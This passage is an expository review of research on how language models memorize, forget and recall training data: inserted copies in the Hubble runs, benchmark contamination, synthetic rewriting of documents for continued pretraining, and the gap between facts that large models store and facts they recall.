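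The number of copies also affects how recently the model saw a text. If the copies are placed at random, on average half the training run remains after a text that appears once, but only about a seventeenth remains after the last copy of a text that appears 16 times. Some of the apparent benefit of repetition therefore comes from recency.

Larger models needed fewer copies. One way to measure this is to take an inserted text and a left-out text and guess that the model saw the one it predicts better. Blind guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, this method was right in the following share of cases:

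| Copies | Little-read books, 1B | Little-read books, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | MMLU questions, 1B | MMLU questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 53.9% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 49.9% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 55.6% | 55.7% | 65.2% | 52.4% | 62.8% |
| 16 | 55.2% | 73.2% | 69.6% | 89.7% | 57.5% | 85.7% |
| 64 | 73.0% | 99.6% | 92.8% | 100% | 74.8% | 100% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

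On the book passages, the smaller model needed 64 copies to reach the level that the larger one reached with 16. A single copy was barely detectable in either. The 53.9% score for one copy of a book passage is only 1.7 points above the 52.2% that the standard model, which had seen none of these passages, scored on the same comparison. The best of the four detection methods tested did a little better on single copies in the larger model, scoring 57.1% on biographies and 58.0% on MMLU questions.

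To study timing, the researchers trained six more one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and put all the copies into one part of the run. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model did not retain them. In checkpoints from these runs, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were appearing and fell once they stopped. When all the copies appeared in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run.

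Banaei and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference between early and late documents. The learning rate may explain this, since it fell towards zero in their run but only to a tenth of its peak in the Hubble runs. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training, but developers can do this only with documents they know about, and a document that slipped past a filter could appear at any point.

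The Hubble researchers also expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize, because other web pages discuss those books more. The smaller models showed no difference, and the larger ones showed only a slight one. So related text elsewhere in the corpus did little to help a model learn a passage's exact wording, though it might still help with questions about the content.

### Recovering personal details from a biography

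The invented biographies in Hubble give seven details about each person in a fixed order. In an example from Wei and colleagues, Dora Sloan is from the United States, was born in Phoenix and went to St. John's College. Her biography then gives her birth date, email address, occupation and a 32-character identifier. To test whether a model knows her college, the researchers could give it the rest of the biography, only the sentences before the college, her name and nationality, or just her name.

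When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data and the prompt contained most of it, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered the details almost perfectly. It did far worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same weakness in models trained only on biographies, whereas the Hubble models were trained mostly on ordinary web text.

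How well the models recalled the identifier depended on the prompt. They could write it out when given the preceding text and could pick it from a list of ten, but when given only the person's name, they wrote a generic sentence about the person instead. Wei and colleagues therefore describe their results as lower bounds, since a better prompt might recover more.

Some details were also easier to recover than others from the same biography. The models could reproduce email addresses with every type of prompt, perhaps because an address like dora@gmail.com contains the person's name. Given only the name and nationality, they picked the right occupation from a list less than half the time, even with many copies, although they chose most other details almost perfectly. Nationality needs a different baseline, because even the standard models could often guess it from a name.

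Getting a model to recite a passage verbatim took more copies than detectably raising the passage's probability. In the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability, but exact recitation of the next 100 tokens began to improve only at 16 copies. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, with a 3-billion-weight model, about 103 billion training tokens, and book excerpts seen between 1 and 128 times. They counted a stretch of 32 tokens as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it exactly. Even by this generous standard, only about 1% of the stretches tested were extractable after ordinary next-token training.

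In another pair of Hubble runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the biographies so that every copy was worded differently. When the prompt supplied everything except one detail, the larger model chose that detail correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. But when the prompt gave only the name and training had included many copies, the larger model did better after training on paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same benefit from varied wording in a less realistic pretraining setup. The benefit depended on model size, since the smaller model could not write out the details after training on paraphrases.

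Details that a text only implies were even harder. The researchers inserted chats between people who had been given short descriptions of themselves, such as being an amazing dancer who dislikes country music, but left the descriptions out of the training data. With 64 copies of the chat, the larger model matched a description to the correct username out of ten at most 34% of the time. When it had to choose among ten descriptions for a given username, it did little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

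### What one copy of a test question does

Developers worry that benchmark questions in the training data will inflate a model's scores, a problem known as test-set contamination. Such contamination also provides evidence about what a model gains from a single document, since a question with its answer is a very short document. However, the test usually repeats the training text almost word for word, so a higher score may reflect recitation more than usable knowledge.

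Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on questions from PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag and PIQA (everyday physical tasks) when those questions had been inserted into the training data just once. They improved little or not at all on questions from the same tests that had not been inserted. Scores on these unseen questions rose slightly for PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag, while scores on unseen WinoGrande questions fell.

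A follow-up by Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured the effect on MMLU in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens. They simulated tests of 500 questions in which 30% had been in the training data, and compared the scores with those of the standard model. Dividing the error in the overall score by 0.3 gives a rough upper limit on the average gain for the contaminated questions:

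| Copies of each contaminated question | Typical error in the whole score | Gain on contaminated questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 6 points |
| 16 | 6.4 points | 21 points |
| 64 or 256 | 13.1 points | 44 points |

(The last column is an upper limit because the typical error also includes random differences between the two models.)

The effect depended heavily on what the model could already do. The error in the overall score was only 0.5 points when the training data contained many copies of questions the standard model found easy, but 29.2 points when it contained many copies of the hardest questions, which means that nearly all of those hardest questions went from wrong to right. The average gain can therefore be small even when the gain on facts the model lacked is large. The study reports this breakdown only for 64 and 256 copies, so it does not establish how much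 one copy helps with a hard question.

WinoGrande is a good test of whether a model has learned more than the wording. Its questions come in pairs that differ by a word or so but have opposite answers. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase. Wei and colleagues inserted only one question from each pair into the training data. The perturbed models then did worse on the other question than on questions from pairs they had never seen, probably because they repeated the memorized answer where it was wrong.

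Changing the question format also lowered accuracy. The researchers inserted some WinoGrande questions as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. Models tested in the other format did worse on inserted questions than on unseen ones. For questions inserted as multiple choice, accuracy on completed sentences fell as the number of copies rose. The right answer was the same in both formats, so repeating the memorized answer would have helped. More training on a text can make a model worse at using its content in another form.

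Models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions answered the original questions no better than chance. But these models had trained on only 100 billion tokens, and a standard model of the larger size trained on that much text scores 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A more capable model might benefit, since Yang and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights gained more than 20 percentage points from training on rephrased benchmark questions.

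The researchers concluded that ELLie, which tests whether a model can work out words left out of a sentence, could not be used to study dilution. Many of its questions share their first sentence, so questions with zero copies in the training data still had near-copies there. Perturbed models scored over 50% even on these questions, while standard models scored close to 0% on the test.

### Forgetting contaminated questions

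The dilution result extends earlier work that covered only test questions. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion weights on web text in which each benchmark question appeared 4 to 144 times. They compared the models' accuracy on these questions with that on 10,000 questions left out of the training text.

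They first varied model size and corpus size separately. On a fixed corpus of 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. In the smallest model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points after training on about 40 tokens per weight, but made no measurable difference after about 300 tokens per weight.

They then increased both together, keeping about 20 tokens per weight. This figure comes from research on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, and is a common estimate of the ratio that uses computing power most efficiently.

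| Weights | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |

The gain from four copies grew from 6 to 16 points over the first three sizes and then levelled off. From these results, Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add as much as 3 points at this ratio. They left single copies out of the main experiments because the differences in early trials were often only one or two points, too small to measure reliably.

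The benefit of many copies could also disappear. In one run, the smallest model trained on the contaminated questions early and then on about 100 tokens of new text per weight. By the end, it did no better on questions it had trained on 144 times than on unseen ones. When it instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some of the benefit remained, so new text seems to contribute to forgetting.

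Larger models also forgot, but more slowly. The researchers inserted four copies of each question into the training data of the OLMo model with 7 billion weights, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After another 25,000 steps, or about 100 billion tokens, the model had lost 87% of this gain. This roughly matches when Chang and colleagues expected the gain from unchanged copies to run out.

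One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate γ and a decay setting λ, the share of an earlier update that remains after T steps is

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts, presumably because later updates also interfere with what earlier ones stored. The Hubble results are consistent with this. With the Hubble settings, weight decay alone would leave about half of an update from the end of the first quarter by the end of the shorter run, but the finished model had not retained the texts from that quarter.

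### Why the largest models remain uncertain

Leading models have far more weights than the Hubble models and train on far more text. A model with more weights gains more from each exposure to a document and forgets it more slowly, but training on more text after the document appears causes more forgetting. How much the model retains from a single document depends on the balance between these effects.

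Models can be roughly compared by their number of training tokens per weight. The larger Hubble models trained on about 12 and 60 tokens per weight. Llama 3 with 405 billion weights would fall between them, since it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per weight. But models with the same ratio can still differ. In the Chinchilla-style series, the gain from four copies more than doubled as the models grew, then levelled off. Nobody has tested whether it stays level at several hundred billion weights.

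How quickly the largest models forget is also unclear. Bordt and colleagues compared OLMo models with about 1 and 7 billion weights and found that the larger one, with 5.9 times as many weights, needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same amount. In the 7-billion-weight model, a document still had a noticeable effect if it appeared within the last 100 billion tokens. If this window were the same for every model, it would cover less than 1% of a 15-trillion-token run. If it grew in proportion to the number of weights, it would be about 6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3 model, or 40% of the run. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the window changes with model size, which is untested. Neither figure is a forecast, because two models are far too few to support an extrapolation to one 59 times larger than the bigger of them.

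The weight-decay formula gives only a loose limit. By that measure, the largest Llama 3 model has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and possibly much more.

Developers could measure this directly by inserting harmless texts at known rates into their own training runs, as the makers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, have done. The follow-up to Hubble proposes using such insertions to correct contaminated test scores and finds that about ten inserted examples are enough to calibrate a detector for heavily repeated questions. But the detectors it tested did little better than chance at detecting single copies.

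## Rewriting a small set of documents in many forms

The Hubble models often needed dozens of copies of a text to learn it, and even then they could fail when the format changed. Other researchers start from a few documents and vary how the training data presents their content. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) give the example of linear algebra, which models learn easily because lecture notes, forum discussions and computer code all present it differently. A new area of mathematics that only a few textbooks cover would be much harder to learn. The researchers tested whether another language model could write the varied presentations that a small set of documents lacks.

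### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

The source texts were 265 articles and short books, from science fiction to journalism, with about 1.3 million tokens. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the people, places and ideas in each document and describe how they are related, two or three at a time. This produced 455 million tokens of synthetic text, about 350 per source token. They then continued pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on this text for two passes, mixing in some ordinary web text so the model would forget less of what it already knew.

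The test had 4,609 questions about the documents. Each question included the document's title and author and had four options, and the model could think before choosing.

| What the model had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its original pretraining only | 39.49% |
| Continued pretraining on the synthetic text | 56.22% |
| Excerpts from the documents in the prompt | 60.35% |
| Both | 62.60% |

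Continued pretraining added 16.73 points, 80% of the 20.86 points gained by putting excerpts from the sources in the prompt. A search system chose the excerpts and nearly always found the right document. But the 80% also depends on how well a small model uses the text in its prompt. GPT-4 scored 86.09% with the whole document in its prompt, so continued pretraining would have compared much less favorably with a stronger model given the sources.

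Training on the original documents left the model below its starting accuracy. Too few passes cannot explain this, because the researchers tried several numbers of passes and kept the best, four. They suggest that training on such a narrow range of text harmed the model's general abilities, and that each fact appeared in too few forms, which leads to problems such as the reversal curse. They also had GPT-4 reword the documents repeatedly. Training on these paraphrases worked better, but accuracy rose much more slowly as text was added than it did with the other synthetic text, so they stopped at 38 million tokens.

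The model trained on the synthetic texts could also use its new knowledge in tasks other than the multiple-choice test. After fine-tuning on general instructions, it summarized articles when given only their titles and authors. When asked for longer summaries, a model trained on the original documents made more false claims but added few correct main points. In one example, the model trained on the synthetic texts compared two articles by the same journalist, although none of those texts had discussed two articles together.

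### How text without new facts can help

In principle, the synthetic text adds no information to the sources. Yang and colleagues argue that it rearranges the sources' content into a form that is easier to learn. A model that learns the links from A to B and from B to C may still miss the link from A to C, as in the two-hop experiments, but a synthetic text can state that link directly.

They turned this idea into a simple mathematical model, in which a language model knows only the links that some training text has stated. Each synthetic text takes two things at random. If a chain of links in the sources leads from the first to the second, the text links the first to everything along the chain. After t such texts, the share of all possible links that the model knows is roughly

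p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share of links that the sources state directly, and C is the share that the synthetic texts can add by following chains. The sum runs over types of pair, where μ(k) is the share of pairs of type k and a_k is the chance that the next text covers a given pair of that type. Knowledge grows quickly at first, then in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, and finally levels off at p + C. Rewriting therefore cannot teach a model more than what follows from the sources. The formula fits the measured accuracies closely, although a curve with this many adjustable parameters would fit many smooth trends.

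GPT-4 might also have added knowledge of its own, since it answered 51.30% of the questions without seeing the documents. A follow-up, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), replaced GPT-4 with a Llama model of the same size as the one being trained. Accuracy was lower for any given amount of text but rose at the same rate. With 334 million tokens, the trained model did better than GPT-4 had done without the documents. This is good evidence that most of the gain did not come from GPT-4's own knowledge.

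The follow-up also measured how much wording the synthetic texts share with the sources. About 3.7% of four-token sequences in the main synthetic text also appeared in the source document, compared with 3.0% in the paraphrases. For eight-token sequences, the figures were 0.2% and 0.5%. Both kinds of text shared little wording with the source, so new wording alone is unlikely to explain why one worked so much better than the other.

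The method also helped with technical material, but less. Yang raised accuracy on exam questions from 48.26% to 53.87% using synthetic text based on 15 lecture transcripts from courses on subjects such as machine learning.

### Paraphrases level off in a second experiment

A team at Meta found the same weakness in paraphrases. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model propose different ways to study each document, such as placing events on a timeline or relating a new fact to familiar ones, and then write texts that carried out these proposals. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on the results and compared this with simpler methods, using about 4 billion words of generated text for each. The tests required free answers, one on obscure facts from Wikipedia and the other on companies' financial reports:

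| What the model had to work with | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Its original pretraining only | 7.42% | 6.00% |
| Training on the source documents, repeated | 15.92% | 10.49% |
| Training on paraphrases | 25.74% | 17.64% |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 47.87% | 17.16% |
| Training on varied study texts | 63.33% | 26.83% |
| The source document in the prompt | 65.85% | 44.36% |

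Adding more paraphrases soon stopped helping, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of ways to reword a document. The varied study texts kept improving accuracy up to the full 4 billion words.

On the Wikipedia questions, training on study texts worked almost as well as having the document in context. A large gap remained on the financial questions, some of which require calculation or logical reasoning. So even with very varied training text, the model was better at using facts in the prompt than facts in its weights.

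### Textbook chapters, blog posts and forum answers about 36 documents

Neither experiment cleanly separates the form of the text from its amount or resembles ordinary pretraining very closely. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, a September 2026 study from the University of Pennsylvania, comes closer to doing both. The researchers used 12 computer science papers, 12 opinions from US federal appeals courts and 12 medical case reports, all published after the training data for the OLMo-2 models ended. They searched that data for the titles and sample sentences and found no matches.

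Language models then wrote two kinds of text about each document. The paraphrases follow the original paragraph by paragraph. The auxiliary views explain the same content as a textbook chapter, a blog post or a question and answer in the style of Stack Exchange.

The tests were also divided into factual questions, which a sentence in the document answers directly, and inference questions, which require the model to work out the answer from one or more statements. One inference question, about a paper on training models from human preferences, asks which computationally demanding quantity the new method does not have to estimate. The paper states in one place that estimating the quantity takes a lot of computation and in another that the quantity cancels out.

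To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained the model on about 41 million tokens of text about the documents in every version of the experiment. When the training data included no auxiliary views, they repeated the originals or paraphrases more often instead. The model saw each original almost 200 times when it trained on originals alone, and each original and paraphrase about 20 times when there were nine paraphrases per original. When it trained only on auxiliary texts, it saw each one about 25 times. The auxiliary views therefore did not benefit from having more distinct text or much less repetition than the paraphrases.

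In the setting closest to real pretraining, the researchers resumed the training of the 7-billion-weight model from a late checkpoint. They kept the original data stream and training settings, with batches of 1,024 sequences, and added text about the documents to each of the next 100 steps. That text made up about a tenth of each batch. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was as follows:

| Added text | Factual questions | Inference questions |
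|---|---|---|
| None (before the 100 steps) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

On the 322 inference questions, repeating the original documents added two or three correct answers, and paraphrases added one or two. Auxiliary views alone added about 31. They also produced the highest accuracy on factual questions, even though the model had never seen the original documents.

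The model trained only on auxiliary views, which explain a document in other forms, was better at choosing the right answer to a question but did worse on cloze tests of factual statements that stayed close to the original wording. It gave the correct endings an average log probability of −11.99, compared with −10.00 for the model trained repeatedly on the original documents.

The auxiliary views might give the answers away, so the researchers checked how often the exact answers appeared in each kind of text. For factual questions, 33% of the answers appeared in the auxiliary views, compared with 70% in the originals. For inference questions, the share was 51% in both. But this check would miss a text that draws the inference in different words. The sample textbook passage in the paper, for instance, explains step by step why the hard-to-compute quantity cancels out, which is most of the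 answer to the inference question. Part of the gain on these questions may therefore come from the model reading a conclusion that the original leaves the reader to draw.

How much the model that wrote the views knew about the subjects mattered little. The researchers tried eleven setups with different models and amounts of reasoning, and factual accuracy after training was between 38.5% and 40.5% with all of them, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. The model that knew least wrote the most useful views. Auxiliary views also improved multiple-choice accuracy in five other models, by 1.2 to 3.3 points on factual questions and 0.3 to 5.9 points on inference questions.

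### Why paraphrases help in some experiments and not in others

In the biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording greatly improved recall, whereas Chang and colleagues found that unchanged copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* attributes the disagreement to batch size. When batches are small, the inserted documents make up much of the text in each one, and the model soon overfits to their exact wording. Paraphrases prevent this, but they add little when batches are large, because the other text in the batch already prevents overfitting.

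The researchers tested this on six of the documents. With batches of 64 sequences, the 7-billion-weight model improved on inference tests for about 20 exposures to the originals and then got sharply worse. When it trained on paraphrases instead, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. With batches of 256, training on the originals remained stable, and the model did nearly as well on inference tests as it did with paraphrases and slightly better on factual tests.

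Since the sequences differ in length, the number of tokens in a batch is easier to compare:

| Experiment | Tokens per batch | Effect of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | about 49,000 | Large improvement |
| *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, small batches | about 260,000 | Improvement in models with 7 billion weights or more |
| *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, closest to pretraining | about 4.2 million | No consistent improvement |
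| Chang and colleagues | about 4.2 million | Smaller immediate gains, slower forgetting |

Batch size is probably not the whole explanation. The larger Hubble model was trained with batches of about 2 million tokens, yet when given only a person's name, it recalled details better after training on paraphrased biographies than on exact copies. The type of test may also matter, since many of Chang and colleagues' tests stay closer to the training text than a question that gives only a name.

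The poor results for paraphrases in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* fit the batch-size account, even though its batches were only about 33,000 tokens. Paraphrases prevented the harm from repeating the originals, but to keep improving, a model also has to learn more from each new version, and additional paraphrases soon add little.

### Larger models gain more from auxiliary views

The 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model gained almost nothing from auxiliary views. A benefit appeared at 7 billion weights and grew up to 32 billion, the largest size the researchers tested. They may have underestimated the effect of size, because they used the same learning rate for every model, although the largest ones had originally trained with higher rates. In the 7-billion-weight model, the advantage of auxiliary views grew with the learning rate.

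To look for a cause, the researchers measured how much training had changed each layer. Compared with repetition, auxiliary views changed the middle and final layers of the 7-billion-weight model more, and a band of layers between them less. The smallest model showed no such pattern. Paraphrases changed the weights most overall, and adding auxiliary views reduced the change. The researchers suggest that larger models combine different explanations into a more general representation, while paraphrases direct training toward absorbing differences in wording. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, but they show only that the benefit and the pattern occur together.

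Gaps in background knowledge may be a simpler explanation for the difference between model sizes. On questions about the basic topics the documents assume, the 1-billion-weight model scored 43.8% and the 7-billion-weight model 68.6%. A textbook explanation is of limited use to a reader who does not know its terms, and the same may be true of a model. In a separate test, the researchers added chapters that taught this background but left out the documents' own findings. These chapters improved results on inference questions about as much as the same amount of extra paraphrasing did. The researchers did not test whether gaps in background knowledge cause the difference between the models.

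### How much variety ordinary training data contains

People create auxiliary views whenever they discuss a document in public. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* gives the example of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models and has often been explained in tutorials, blog posts and forum answers. The researchers also trained models on texts that people had written about two documents, and again the benefit grew with model size. Two documents are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that the effect is not limited to tidy machine-written text.

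Most documents get far less attention. The Pennsylvania study points out that new scientific papers generally lack the surrounding explanations that established knowledge has. Even several appearances on the web may not be enough. Lin, Berges and colleagues note that every major model has seen the information in Wikipedia more than once, yet Llama 3.1 answered only 7.42% of their Wikipedia questions before the extra training. (The score is low partly because the questions come from SimpleQA, whose makers chose questions that models found difficult.)

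Some developers now add variety themselves by having models rewrite training data:

- *KORMo* (2025), the report on an open Korean and English model, lists about 1 trillion tokens of synthetic text based on web pages, out of a total of about 3.5 trillion.
- *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of 8.2 trillion tokens that includes synthetic text generated from existing documents.
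- *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, lists rewritten text in two of its five main data collections.

In the *Kimi K2* experiment, ten rewrites raised accuracy on SimpleQA by 5.2 points. The rewrites differed in style and perspective, and a further check compared their meaning with the original's. But the Kimi Team rewrote each collection at most twice for the actual training data, so the finished model got less variety than the experiment tested.

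Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent found smaller benefits from two standard methods. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, applied both to Wikipedia. WRAP rewrites passages in four styles, while Nemotron-CC turns them into five kinds of text, including lists of facts and questions with answers. The researchers compared these with their own method, which first extracts individual facts and then generates text about each one. They continued the pretraining of two models on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text:

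| Added text | SimpleQA, 7B | PopQA, 7B | SimpleQA, 32B | PopQA, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.63% | 23.06% | 5.94% | 29.17% |
| WRAP | 3.99% | 25.74% | 7.10% | 32.46% |
| Nemotron-CC | 3.99% | 26.42% | 6.82% | 33.01% |
| Text about individual facts | 5.63% | 29.80% | 9.11% | 37.22% |

The first row shows the models before any extra training, so the gains also include the effect of seeing more text about Wikipedia's contents. The results are modest partly because rewriting loses information. For articles with at least 100 facts, the WRAP texts contained only 61.2% of the facts and the Nemotron-CC texts 66.5%. The rewrites tended to leave out minor people, minor places and individual table rows, and to reduce exact dates to years.

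The amount of generated text also matters. Lin, Berges and colleagues applied their method to all of Wikipedia and generated 1 trillion tokens from 6 million articles, or about 170,000 per article. After training on this text, a model with 8 billion weights did better on SimpleQA than Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. The Tencent experiment used about 3,000 generated tokens per article, and *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* used 1.7 million per document. A developer who rewrites each text once or twice therefore generates far less text per document than the experiments with the largest gains.

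These experiments all used harmless texts and tested answers to questions, so we can only infer what they imply for a leaked hazardous document. If the document appears in only one form and isn't discussed elsewhere in the training data, the model will probably gain little usable knowledge from it, since even almost 200 repetitions of the original texts barely improved a 7-billion-weight model's answers to inference questions. A document that other pages explain and discuss is a greater concern, especially with larger models, so it matters whether the hazard filter catches those pages too. If the developer rewrites training documents, one missed document could also become several, although a few rewrites would probably add much less usable knowledge than those in the experiments and might lose details. Running the filter again on the rewritten text would give the developer another chance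 to catch it.

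## What large current models store but cannot recall

The small models trained on invented biographies often stored facts that they could not use to answer questions. Calderon and colleagues measured how common this is in 13 models from Google and OpenAI, from the small Gemma 3 models to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They had no access to the weights or training data of the largest models, so they used only each model's answers to judge what it had stored. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. Each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, for a total of about 4.5 million answers.

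### When a model encodes a fact and when it knows it

One of the facts comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions test encoding. The first gives the model the article up to just before Paterson's name and has it continue the sentence. The second gives the same text and asks for the bassist's name.

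Four more questions test knowledge without providing the article. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band. Each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one in everyday language. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

The score for a question is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

This leaves out answers that are only partly right or impossible to grade. A model counts as encoding a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, which it always answers without thinking. It counts as knowing the fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions.

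Suppose Wikipedia had an article on Tarrow, the maker of the bread slicer, which named the baker Hilda Marsh as its founder. A model might score as follows:

| Question | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 5 of 8 (0.63) | not used |
| Name the founder, given the article's opening | 7 of 8 (0.88) | not used |
| Who founded Tarrow? (article's wording) | 8 of 8 (1.00) | 8 of 8 (1.00) |
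| Who founded Tarrow? (everyday wording) | 6 of 8 (0.75) | 8 of 8 (1.00) |
| Which company did Marsh found? (article's wording) | 4 of 7 (0.57) | 7 of 8 (0.88) |
| Which company did Marsh found? (everyday wording) | 4 of 8 (0.50) | 6 of 8 (0.75) |

(In the fifth row, one answer was too vague to grade.)

The model encodes the fact. Without thinking it does not know it, because the last score is exactly 0.5 and has to be higher. With thinking, all four scores are high enough. The fact therefore belongs to the second of five profiles:

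| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

### Nearly everything stored, up to a third not recalled

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. The table gives the results for six of the 13 models, as shares of all the facts:

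| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

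Adding the last two columns gives the facts that a model encodes but does not know without thinking. They make up 26% of the total for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 25% to 33%.)

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a model has to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact but all four to know it. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74.0%, but all four for only about 65%. So it can recall many of the facts that count as not recalled, but only in one direction. The main findings still hold when the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 0.99. The leading models encode nearly all the facts, and there are still more than 10% that they know only with thinking.

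Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves encoding but not necessarily recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of tested facts that the model encodes but cannot recall without thinking rose from about 14% with 1 billion weights to 40% with 27 billion. But the larger model also encodes far more facts, so there are more that it could fail to recall. Of the facts each model encodes, the smallest recalls about 6% without thinking and the largest 47%, so by this measure recall improved greatly with size.

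The researchers compared questions worded like the article with everyday ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. Wording mattered much more for small models that had seen each biography in a single version. The large models may be less sensitive to wording because the web states most Wikipedia facts in many different ways.

### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues classed facts as popular or rare by the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages, a rough proxy for how often the facts appear in training data. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. All the leading models showed this pattern, while the smallest models also encoded far fewer of the rare facts.

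When the leading models get this kind of fact wrong, the cause is more often failed recall than missing knowledge. Earlier studies had mostly attributed errors about obscure subjects to missing knowledge.

### Reverse questions

When they had to produce the answer, all but one of the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. In multiple choice, nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The older reading of the reversal curse, based on experiments like those of Berglund and colleagues, is that a model that learns "A is B" stores no link from B back to A. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no such link should also struggle with reverse questions in multiple choice. Because the models didn't, the researchers conclude that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling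 it in one.

The evidence supports a weaker claim, because a model can work forwards from the options, as in the multiple-choice tests by Lin and colleagues. When asked which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, it can go through the four bands listed and recall who formed each one. A model that can answer in both directions may still have stored each direction separately, as the experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest.

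The studies also tested different kinds of facts. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of the facts it encodes, whereas models trained on a fact in only one order scored close to zero. Golovneva and colleagues point out that the web probably states the most common facts in both directions, while many rarer facts appear only once and so in only one direction. GPT-5 may have learned many of the reverse links from text that states them. The new results show that reverse questions about well-documented facts are often a recall problem, but they don't refute the older interpretation for facts that appear in only one order.

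### How thinking helps a model recall a fact

Thinking let models trained for it recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

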